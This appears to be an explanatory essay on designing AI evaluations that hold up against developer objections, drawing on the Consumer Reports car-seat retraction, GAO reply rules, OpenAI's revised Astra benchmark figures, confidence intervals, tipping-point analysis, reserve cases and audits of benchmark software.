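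The magazine had wanted to simulate a side impact at 38 mph, the speed at which the US regulator, NHTSA, tests cars. Fitzgerald (2007), in *Consumer Reports vows to do better*, explains that the outside lab tested the seats as if the struck car moved away at the full 38 mph, when it would move away at about half that speed. If two cars of equal mass stick together, momentum is conserved (mv = 2mu), so the final speed u is half the original speed v. A car would therefore have to be hit at 76 mph to move away at 38 mph, and that collision has four times the energy of the one the magazine described.

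Consumer Reports gave NHTSA its data only a few days before publishing, according to Edmunds' *Are infants safe in their car seats*. NHTSA noticed the speed problem while analysing the data, then tested 11 of the 12 seats itself, and all 11 stayed in their bases.

The magazine withdrew its report on 18 January, two weeks after publication and a day after the first evidence of the error. In its statement, Consumer Reports (2007) named the suspected fault and credited NHTSA with raising it. It reminded parents that any child seat is safer than none, and asked them to suspend judgment on individual products until it finished new tests. According to KPBS's *'Consumer Reports' Retracts Car-Seat Critique* (2007), the reminder was important because about 100 anxious parents had contacted NHTSA on the night the report came out.

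Consumer Reports also wrote to nearly six million subscribers and hired two crash-test experts to investigate, according to The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007). The experts mainly blamed the magazine's decision to develop the test without much outside advice. The magazine had sought little advice partly because it limited contact with government and industry to protect its independence.

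Afterwards, the head of Consumers Union promised to consult more experts when designing tests, but said the magazine didn't have to share its results ahead of time. Better consultation might well have prevented this error, but an expert who approves a plan can't see whether a lab has misunderstood it. NHTSA found the problem in the data, and would probably have found it in time if it had received the data a few weeks before publication.

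### A right of reply

*Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, part of the standards set by the US Government Accountability Office, requires US government auditors to give the officials they audit a chance to comment, and to report those officials' views along with their own findings. If the officials disagree, the auditors change the report where a comment is valid and supported by evidence, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. If the officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors can publish anyway and say that they received no comments.

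Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies. At fixed points in the audit, a company could correct errors in a draft, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The final record would include its responses "where appropriate", and how the auditors dealt with them. This is weaker than GAO's rule, because "where appropriate" leaves room to omit an awkward exchange.

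Unlike the GAO rule on officials' views, the proposal also includes a way to resolve disputes. If the auditor and the company can't agree, they go to arbitration or a similar process, which must not significantly delay the audit. Arbitration makes sense for deciding whether a passage reveals a trade secret, because that has to be settled before publication. It makes less sense for disputes over the conclusions, because an arbitrator who could rewrite them would take the final decision away from the evaluator, and readers can compare both sides' published arguments for themselves.

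An AI evaluator could publish a hash of its finished draft, then send the draft to the developer with the prompts, settings and failed transcripts. At the same time, it would announce a deadline for the developer's reply, such as ten working days later. If the failure could hurt someone before then, the evaluator should set an earlier deadline and warn users immediately.

The developer replies in two parts. The first lists factual corrections, such as "you ran version 5.5, not 5.6", each with the passage in question and the evidence that it is wrong. The second states disagreements, such as "that answer was reasonable advice", within a word limit. GAO makes a similar distinction between technical comments, which concern facts or editing, and substantive comments, which concern methods, findings or conclusions.

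Some objections are hard to classify. NHTSA's objection to the car seat tests was about method, but it was also a factual correction, since the lab's data showed that the speed was wrong. So the evaluator shouldn't rely on how the developer labels an objection, or dismiss every complaint about method as a matter of opinion. If a record or a quick rerun can settle the point, the evaluator should check it before publishing.

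The evaluator then corrects the errors it has confirmed and publishes the developer's statement with its own answer. One reply from each side is enough, as in AMTSO's rules for antivirus tests. If a correction undermines the main finding, the evaluator should postpone publication and test again. The evaluator decides whether the correction is right, so this doesn't give the developer a veto.

The report should also list every change the evaluator made after the developer saw the draft. GAO lets auditors decide whether to mention technical comments, but AI evaluators need a stricter rule because readers may suspect that the developer had the conclusions softened. METR could only assure readers that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions. An evaluator that published a hash of its draft can later release the draft so that anyone can compare it with the final report. If the draft contains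 secrets, a neutral inspector can make the comparison.

A developer may use the reply period to fix the fault. This helps users, and the report should mention the fix, but the finding still applies to the version the evaluator tested. The evaluator can rerun the test on the new version and publish that result with its own date.

### OpenAI's changing figures for Astra

Developers also publish comparisons that need correcting. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement to show how several figures changed within about a day. OpenAI first published the announcement on 3 September, then took it down and republished it that afternoon.

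| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 pm | 3 September, about 5:20 pm | 4 September, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, stayed at 97.6%. Its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank to 14.6 because Fable 5.1's score changed. Some changes did not help OpenAI. On a health benchmark, for example, the scores of two Anthropic models rose by one or two points.

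OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates of how the available models perform. Variation of a few points could explain the smaller changes, but Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points is larger than that. Whether the halved hallucination rate was noise is also hard to judge, because two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report didn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, the change from 4.2% to 2% would be about twice its standard error, treating the runs as independent. With 5,000, it would be more than six times its standard error, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

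In another change, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% on the published page. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. It states on the page that it reports the best score at any effort level, so it may have switched to a better run. A one-line note would have explained the change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini he would like companies to routinely explain such revisions.

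### Keeping a dated change log

*Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says that a journal should publish a correction notice as soon as possible, list the changes with their dates, archive every earlier version, and mark the old versions so that readers can find the new one. It reserves corrections for errors of fact that the researchers should have recognised at the time, and leaves matters of debate to letters or new papers. In a dispute over an AI evaluation, this distinction would stop the developer from presenting its disagreement as a correction that the evaluator refuses to make.

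A good log entry for an AI evaluation might read: "12 March, 14:00. Failure rate for Model B changed from 12% to 9%. Six of the 200 cases had a wrong answer key. The developer reported two, and the evaluator found four more by checking all 200. Model A's rate stays at 7%. Model B still fails more often." Readers can see what changed, why, who found the errors, whether the conclusion still holds, and that the evaluator checked both models. If the evaluator had checked only the cases that the developer complained about, the corrections would probably have favoured Model B.

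The log should include reruns that didn't change the published figure. Otherwise a developer, or an evaluator, could rerun every disappointing test and keep the better result. That distorts the published figure, just as publishing the best of several variants did on Chatbot Arena. A figure from a different harness or effort level should appear next to the old one as a new result, not a correction, because the old figure was right for its own conditions.

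If an error removes the support for a finding, the evaluator should do more than log it. GAO's *Discovery of Insufficient Evidence after Report Release* tells auditors to notify the report's known users through the same channels they used to distribute it, take it off their website and post a public notice of the removal. They then decide whether to do more work and reissue it. An AI evaluator, however, should keep the withdrawn version available with a clear warning at the top, as journals do with earlier versions, so that critics can see the original claims.

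Deciding how much to withdraw can be difficult. Consumer Reports withdrew its whole article even though nobody had found an error in its frontal crash test data. Its ratings used both kinds of test, so leaving them up would have misled parents. If an AI evaluator publishes separate results for each test, it can withdraw one and leave the others in place.

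## How can a test be planned around the objections it will meet?

An evaluator can predict most of the objections a developer will raise because the same ones recur across disputes. Before the test, the evaluator can therefore decide how to check each objection and what result would lead it to concede.

This example and its numbers are invented. A health assistant answers questions about medicines, and an evaluator suspects that some of its advice is unsafe. The evaluator tests only questions from adults who already take a prescription medicine and ask whether they can add one sold without a prescription. A pharmacists' helpline supplies 5,000 anonymised questions of this kind. The evaluator draws 450 at random, no two from the same caller, so that the cases are independent. It tests the assistant on 300 and seals the other 150. An answer counts as unsafe if it approves a combination that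 a standard drug reference says to avoid.

Before the test, the evaluator writes down the claim it will check: "The assistant gives unsafe advice in more than 10% of these situations." It will publish the claim only if the whole 95% interval is above 10%. In the test, the assistant gives unsafe advice in 60 of the 300 cases, or 20%.

### The Wilson interval

The rough interval formula from the section on sampling works badly in small tests and when failures are very rare or very common. If a model passes all 20 cases, for example, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate, although 20 passes can't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of AI tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals of this type contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the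 Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate θ that is compatible with the observed rate p, in the sense that

|p − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96

The rough formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, while this one calculates it from each candidate θ. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

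[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 60 failures in 300 cases, the Wilson interval is 15.9% to 24.9%, so the claim holds. The rough formula gives almost the same answer here, 15.5% to 24.5%. For the model that passed all 20 cases, the Wilson interval is a much more sensible 0% to 16%. Whether or not the two formulas differ much, the evaluator should name the one it will use in its registered plan, or the developer can ask why it chose that one.

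### How many failures would the developer have to overturn?

The interval accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but the developer is more likely to argue that particular answers were acceptable. Tipping-point analysis, a method used in clinical trials, can help with this objection. Researchers change the uncertain data step by step until the conclusion no longer holds, then consider whether a change that large is plausible.

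*Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial* describes one such check. The trial compared inhalers for a chronic lung disease, and fewer patients died on a three-drug inhaler than on a two-drug one. The researchers didn't know whether ten patients on the three-drug inhaler and five on the two-drug inhaler were still alive after a year. Even if eight of those ten had died and all five others had lived, the difference would have been statistically significant, though only just.

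The same calculation is easy for the health assistant. The Wilson interval is entirely above 10% when the number of failures is greater than

0.1n + 1.96 × √(0.09n)

For 300 cases this is 30 + 10.2 = 40.2, so the claim needs at least 41 failures. The lower bound is 10.2% with 41 failures and 9.9% with 40. To defeat the claim, the developer therefore has to overturn 20 of the 60 failures.

The evaluator can do this calculation before the test to decide how many cases to include. The table assumes a 20% failure rate.

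| Cases | Failures | Fewest failures that support "more than 10%" | Failures the developer must overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| 300 | 60 | 41 | 20 |
| 600 | 120 | 75 | 46 |

The wording of the claim matters as much as the number of cases. If the evaluator had claimed "more than 15%", it would have needed 58 failures, and the developer could have defeated the claim by overturning three failures.

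Once the developer overturns 20 failures, the evidence is too weak to establish a rate above 10%. That doesn't show that the rate is below 10%, because the observed rate doesn't fall to 10% until the developer overturns 30. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* makes the same distinction in a simulated medical example, where the interval reached zero well before the estimate did.

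A closely related number in medicine, the fragility index, is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial to lose its statistical significance. *The Statistical Fragility of Operative vs Nonoperative Management for Achilles Tendon Rupture* reports that critics call the index "a P value in disguise", and *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* objects that its inventors never tested it properly with simulations. The first criticism also applies to the count of 20, since anyone can calculate it from the 60 and the 300. But the count is still useful in a dispute because the two sides argue about individual answers, and the count shows how many of those arguments the developer has to win.

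Some of the 60 failures are easier to dispute than others. *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* (Baer, Fremes and colleagues, 2021) keeps the observed outcomes fixed and varies only those of patients who dropped out. An AI evaluator can likewise separate clear failures from doubtful ones. Suppose two blinded pharmacists independently called 48 of the answers unsafe and disagreed about the other 12. Even if the developer wins all 12, the remaining 48 are enough to support the finding. To overturn it, the developer would also have to win eight of the answers that both pharmacists called unsafe.

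Anyone who rescores the disputed answers shouldn't know that the developer needs 20. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* gives similar advice for trials, where experts may have to judge whether a tipping point is plausible. Knowing the number in advance can bias their opinions.

Finding the tipping point takes more work for a ranking, because some results influence the order more than others. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to search for the most influential votes on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. They found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, could change which model came first. The method recalculates the ranking without those votes, so any reversal it finds is real, but it can miss others.

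### What the count leaves out

The count applies if the developer disputes failures one at a time, but some objections affect many at once. If the evaluator's harness had accidentally switched off the assistant's drug database, correcting that might remove all 60 failures. A new definition can have a similar effect, as it did for heart attacks after surgery in the EXCEL trial.

A biased choice of cases is even harder to detect from the number of failures. People may phone a helpline mainly about combinations that already worry them, while the assistant's users also ask about ordinary ones. All 60 failures could then be genuine even if the failure rate among the assistant's users is below 10%.

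The count also has to include passed answers that should have failed. If new judges overturn 25 failures but find six unsafe answers among the 240 that had passed, the total is 41 failures and the claim still holds.

### A table of expected objections

The evaluator should plan an analysis for each objection it expects. In its guideline on missing trial data, the European medicines regulator, EMA (2024), explains that researchers will almost always need sensitivity analyses because the main analysis depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

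For the health assistant, the plan might look like this.

| Expected objection | Planned analysis | The evaluator concedes if… |
|---|---|---|
| "You used the wrong settings." | Run all 300 cases with the default settings and again with the developer's recommended ones | 40 or fewer failures remain with the recommended settings. The claim then covers only the default. |
| "Those questions aren't typical." | Ask the developer how often users mention each type of medicine, and weight the results to match | The weighted interval includes 10%. The claim then covers only helpline questions. |
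| "This hardly ever comes up." | Multiply the failure rate by the share of conversations that involve these situations | The developer supplies a share that others can check. The evaluator then publishes the overall rate too. |
| "A pharmacist would do no better." | Score the helpline's original answers in the same way, with the source hidden | The pharmacists fail about as often. The evaluator then drops any suggestion that the assistant is worse. |
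| "Those answers were fine." | Have two new blinded pharmacists score all 300 answers, including the passes | 40 or fewer failures remain |
| "You got an unlucky run." | Run all 300 cases again a week later | The second run has 40 or fewer failures |
| "You tuned the test against us." | Publish the sealed plan and run the reserve | The reserve doesn't support the claim |

Evaluators are most likely to leave out the last column. Without it, an evaluator that gets 38 failures with the recommended settings can decide afterwards that those settings don't matter. Some concessions narrow the claim without defeating it. For instance, if these situations make up 2% of all conversations, a 20% failure rate in them amounts to only 0.4% of conversations overall, but the advice is no safer for someone who asks one of these questions.

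A true claim can also fail one of these checks by chance. A second run on 300 new cases has well under a 1% chance of producing 40 or fewer failures if the true failure rate is 20%, but nearly a one in four chance if the rate is 15%. Reruns of the same cases usually vary less. An evaluator that expects a rate close to its threshold needs more cases or a more modest claim.

### Keeping a reserve of unused cases

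The 150 sealed cases are reserved for any dispute the planned analyses don't settle. They can show whether the result depends on the particular 300 cases or on choices the evaluator made while working with them.

The evaluator should decide in advance how it will interpret the retest. By the same formula, 23 or more failures in 150 cases put the whole interval above 10%, and the evaluator repeats its claim. Seven or fewer put the whole interval below 10%, and it withdraws the claim. For any number in between, it publishes both results and describes the claim as unconfirmed. If the true failure rate is 20%, the retest has about a 94% chance of confirming the claim.

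Pooling the two sets of results would be a mistake, because the retest could not change the conclusion. The claim needs 58 failures in the 450 combined cases, and the evaluator already has 60, so the pooled result would support the claim even if the assistant answered every reserve question safely.

A reserve is easy to spoil, so the evaluator has to split the cases at random before testing and seal the reserve with the rest of the plan. Ideally, someone outside the team keeps the file. Nobody should send the reserve questions to any version of the assistant, even to check that the software works, because the developer may log every request. If an objection leads the evaluator to change a prompt or a scoring rule, the evaluator should make the change using the original 300 cases and register it before anyone opens the reserve.

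Medical advice also changes. If the drug reference has a new edition by the retest, a pharmacist who hasn't seen any of the assistant's answers should update the answer key. If the assistant has also changed, the evaluator should run the reserve cases on the old version too, if it is still available. The reserve cases are no longer secret after one use, so a further retest needs new ones.

The evaluator can't use the reserve to answer the objection that helpline questions aren't typical, because its cases came from the same helpline. For that, the evaluator would need questions from another source.

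### Errors the evaluator makes itself

So far the example has assumed that the evaluator's software works. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, document how badly that assumption can fail. They checked five safety benchmarks on two small open models by editing the test questions and seeing whether the scores responded as they should. For example, changing a question's format should not affect the score, but changing its meaning often should. They kept finding faults in their own software, which they sorted into five types.

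| Fault | What happened in their study | How it could happen to the health assistant's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| An edit has no effect | On two benchmarks, a change to the answer labels never reached the text that the model saw | The "recommended settings" are never switched on, so both runs use the default |
| The software misreads answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong | The software counts every unusually worded answer as unsafe |
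| The scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | A model scored 99% on a bias test because the software had marked the stereotyped sentence as correct | The answer key for some medicines is reversed |
| The error calculation ignores pairing | It treated original and edited versions of the same questions as unrelated | The evaluator compares two settings as if each had its own 300 cases |
| The measure doesn't suit the test | It penalised a model for giving the same answer when only a person's group changed, which is what a fair model should do | The evaluator marks the assistant down for giving men and women the same correct advice |

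None of these faults is visible in a headline figure. The 99% looked like nearly perfect fairness. Seven of the ten verdicts changed after the repairs. The researchers introduced one of the faults themselves while fixing another, and noticed it only when they inspected the scores behind each result.

Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit. The edits must reach the text that the software scores, and the software must read at least 95% of the answers. The model must do clearly better than guessing. When the result is a ratio, its denominator can't be close to zero. The error calculation must keep paired questions together. Auditors must state in the report how a good model should respond to each edit. After every repair, they must also inspect the new scores and have an automatic test that would catch the old fault.

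None of the researchers' own ten results qualified as "confirmatory", the highest of their categories. Three weren't eligible for the analysis, three depended on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check and two were exploratory. No result could have qualified under the researchers' rules, because they had proposed the last two checks but not fully put them in place, so this doesn't mean that the benchmarks are bad. The case study does show that careful people can produce publishable numbers from broken software, though a single small study can't establish how common these faults are.

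A developer facing a bad result has good reason to look for such faults, so the evaluator should have someone look for them first. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes how the organisers paid five critics $200 each to find errors in a psychology paper that was ready to submit. The critics had different specialties and full access to the data and code. In three weeks they filed 107 reports. A neutral arbiter judged that these contained 18 separate critical issues, and five of the errors were major. The researchers who had written the paper held it back and began a new study. The exercise cost $1,660, including the charity donations the organisers made for each critical issue.

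Lakens and Tiokhin tried a hostile review on only one paper, so they conclude only that it is feasible. They add that the study would have been much better if the critics had seen it before the researchers collected their data. An AI evaluator should therefore ask for two hostile reviews, one of the plan and one of the draft report with all the outputs. The reviewer should argue the developer's case as strongly as possible and get the same fee whatever they find. Someone outside the team should decide which problems are serious.

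The evaluator should keep a log of the errors. Li and colleagues recommend recording, among other things, how each error looked in the reported numbers, how someone found it, whether an earlier fix had introduced it, and how much correcting it changed the result. A developer's lawyers might quote such a log, as Suzuki's lawyers used Consumers Union's videos, but a record of errors corrected before publication would probably help rebut a charge of recklessness. If the evaluator ignored serious objections, however, a record of them would support the charge, so an evaluator shouldn't commission a hostile review unless it is prepared to delay the report.

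### Where a small team should start

A team of two or three people can't do all of this. It should start by writing down the exact claim and filling in the table of objections, which takes an afternoon and may show that the test isn't worth running. If the team has the resources for only 50 cases and expects a 20% failure rate, a single successful objection would defeat the claim. It could find the resources to test more, or use the 50 to show that the failure occurs without claiming a rate.

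Next, the team should run a small batch and read 30 randomly chosen answers next to their scores. If a fault in the software affects a tenth of the answers, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one affected answer. After that, any money left is probably best spent on a day of an outside critic's time.

Many small teams will want to use an AI judge for scoring. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against calculating intervals or significance from an AI judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards. The remedy is to correct the failure rate calculated from the judge's scores, using a random sample that people have scored, as in the section on severity. The interval also has to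 allow for uncertainty in the correction, which Arawjo's free software does automatically. The software requires at least 15 human scores, but more are better. The sample shouldn't include answers the team used to adjust the judge's instructions.

For a team with only 150 cases, it makes more sense to use them all and write new ones if a dispute develops than to reserve 50 for a retest. Reserving 50 would weaken the original test, and the retest would be nearly useless. Even if the true failure rate were 20%, the 50 cases would have only about a 56% chance of producing the ten failures needed to confirm the claim.

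### Objections that no design can remove

The evaluator chose the 10% threshold, and the developer can always reply that a 20% failure rate is acceptable for a free service that tells people to check with a pharmacist. Further testing can't settle that disagreement. The developer can also replace the assistant the day after publication and say that the result is out of date, which will be true until someone tests the new version. And a test of written answers can't show how many people would have followed the advice.

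A developer can also nearly always find another reasonable way to analyse the data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five researchers independently reanalysed each of 100 claims, each from a different published study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion and only 2% found the opposite effect, but all the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Analysing a failure rate involves fewer choices than most of those studies did, but a company that hires enough analysts will probably find one who disagrees. The evaluator can ask that analyst to name the choice that changes the result and explain why someone would have made it before seeing the data.
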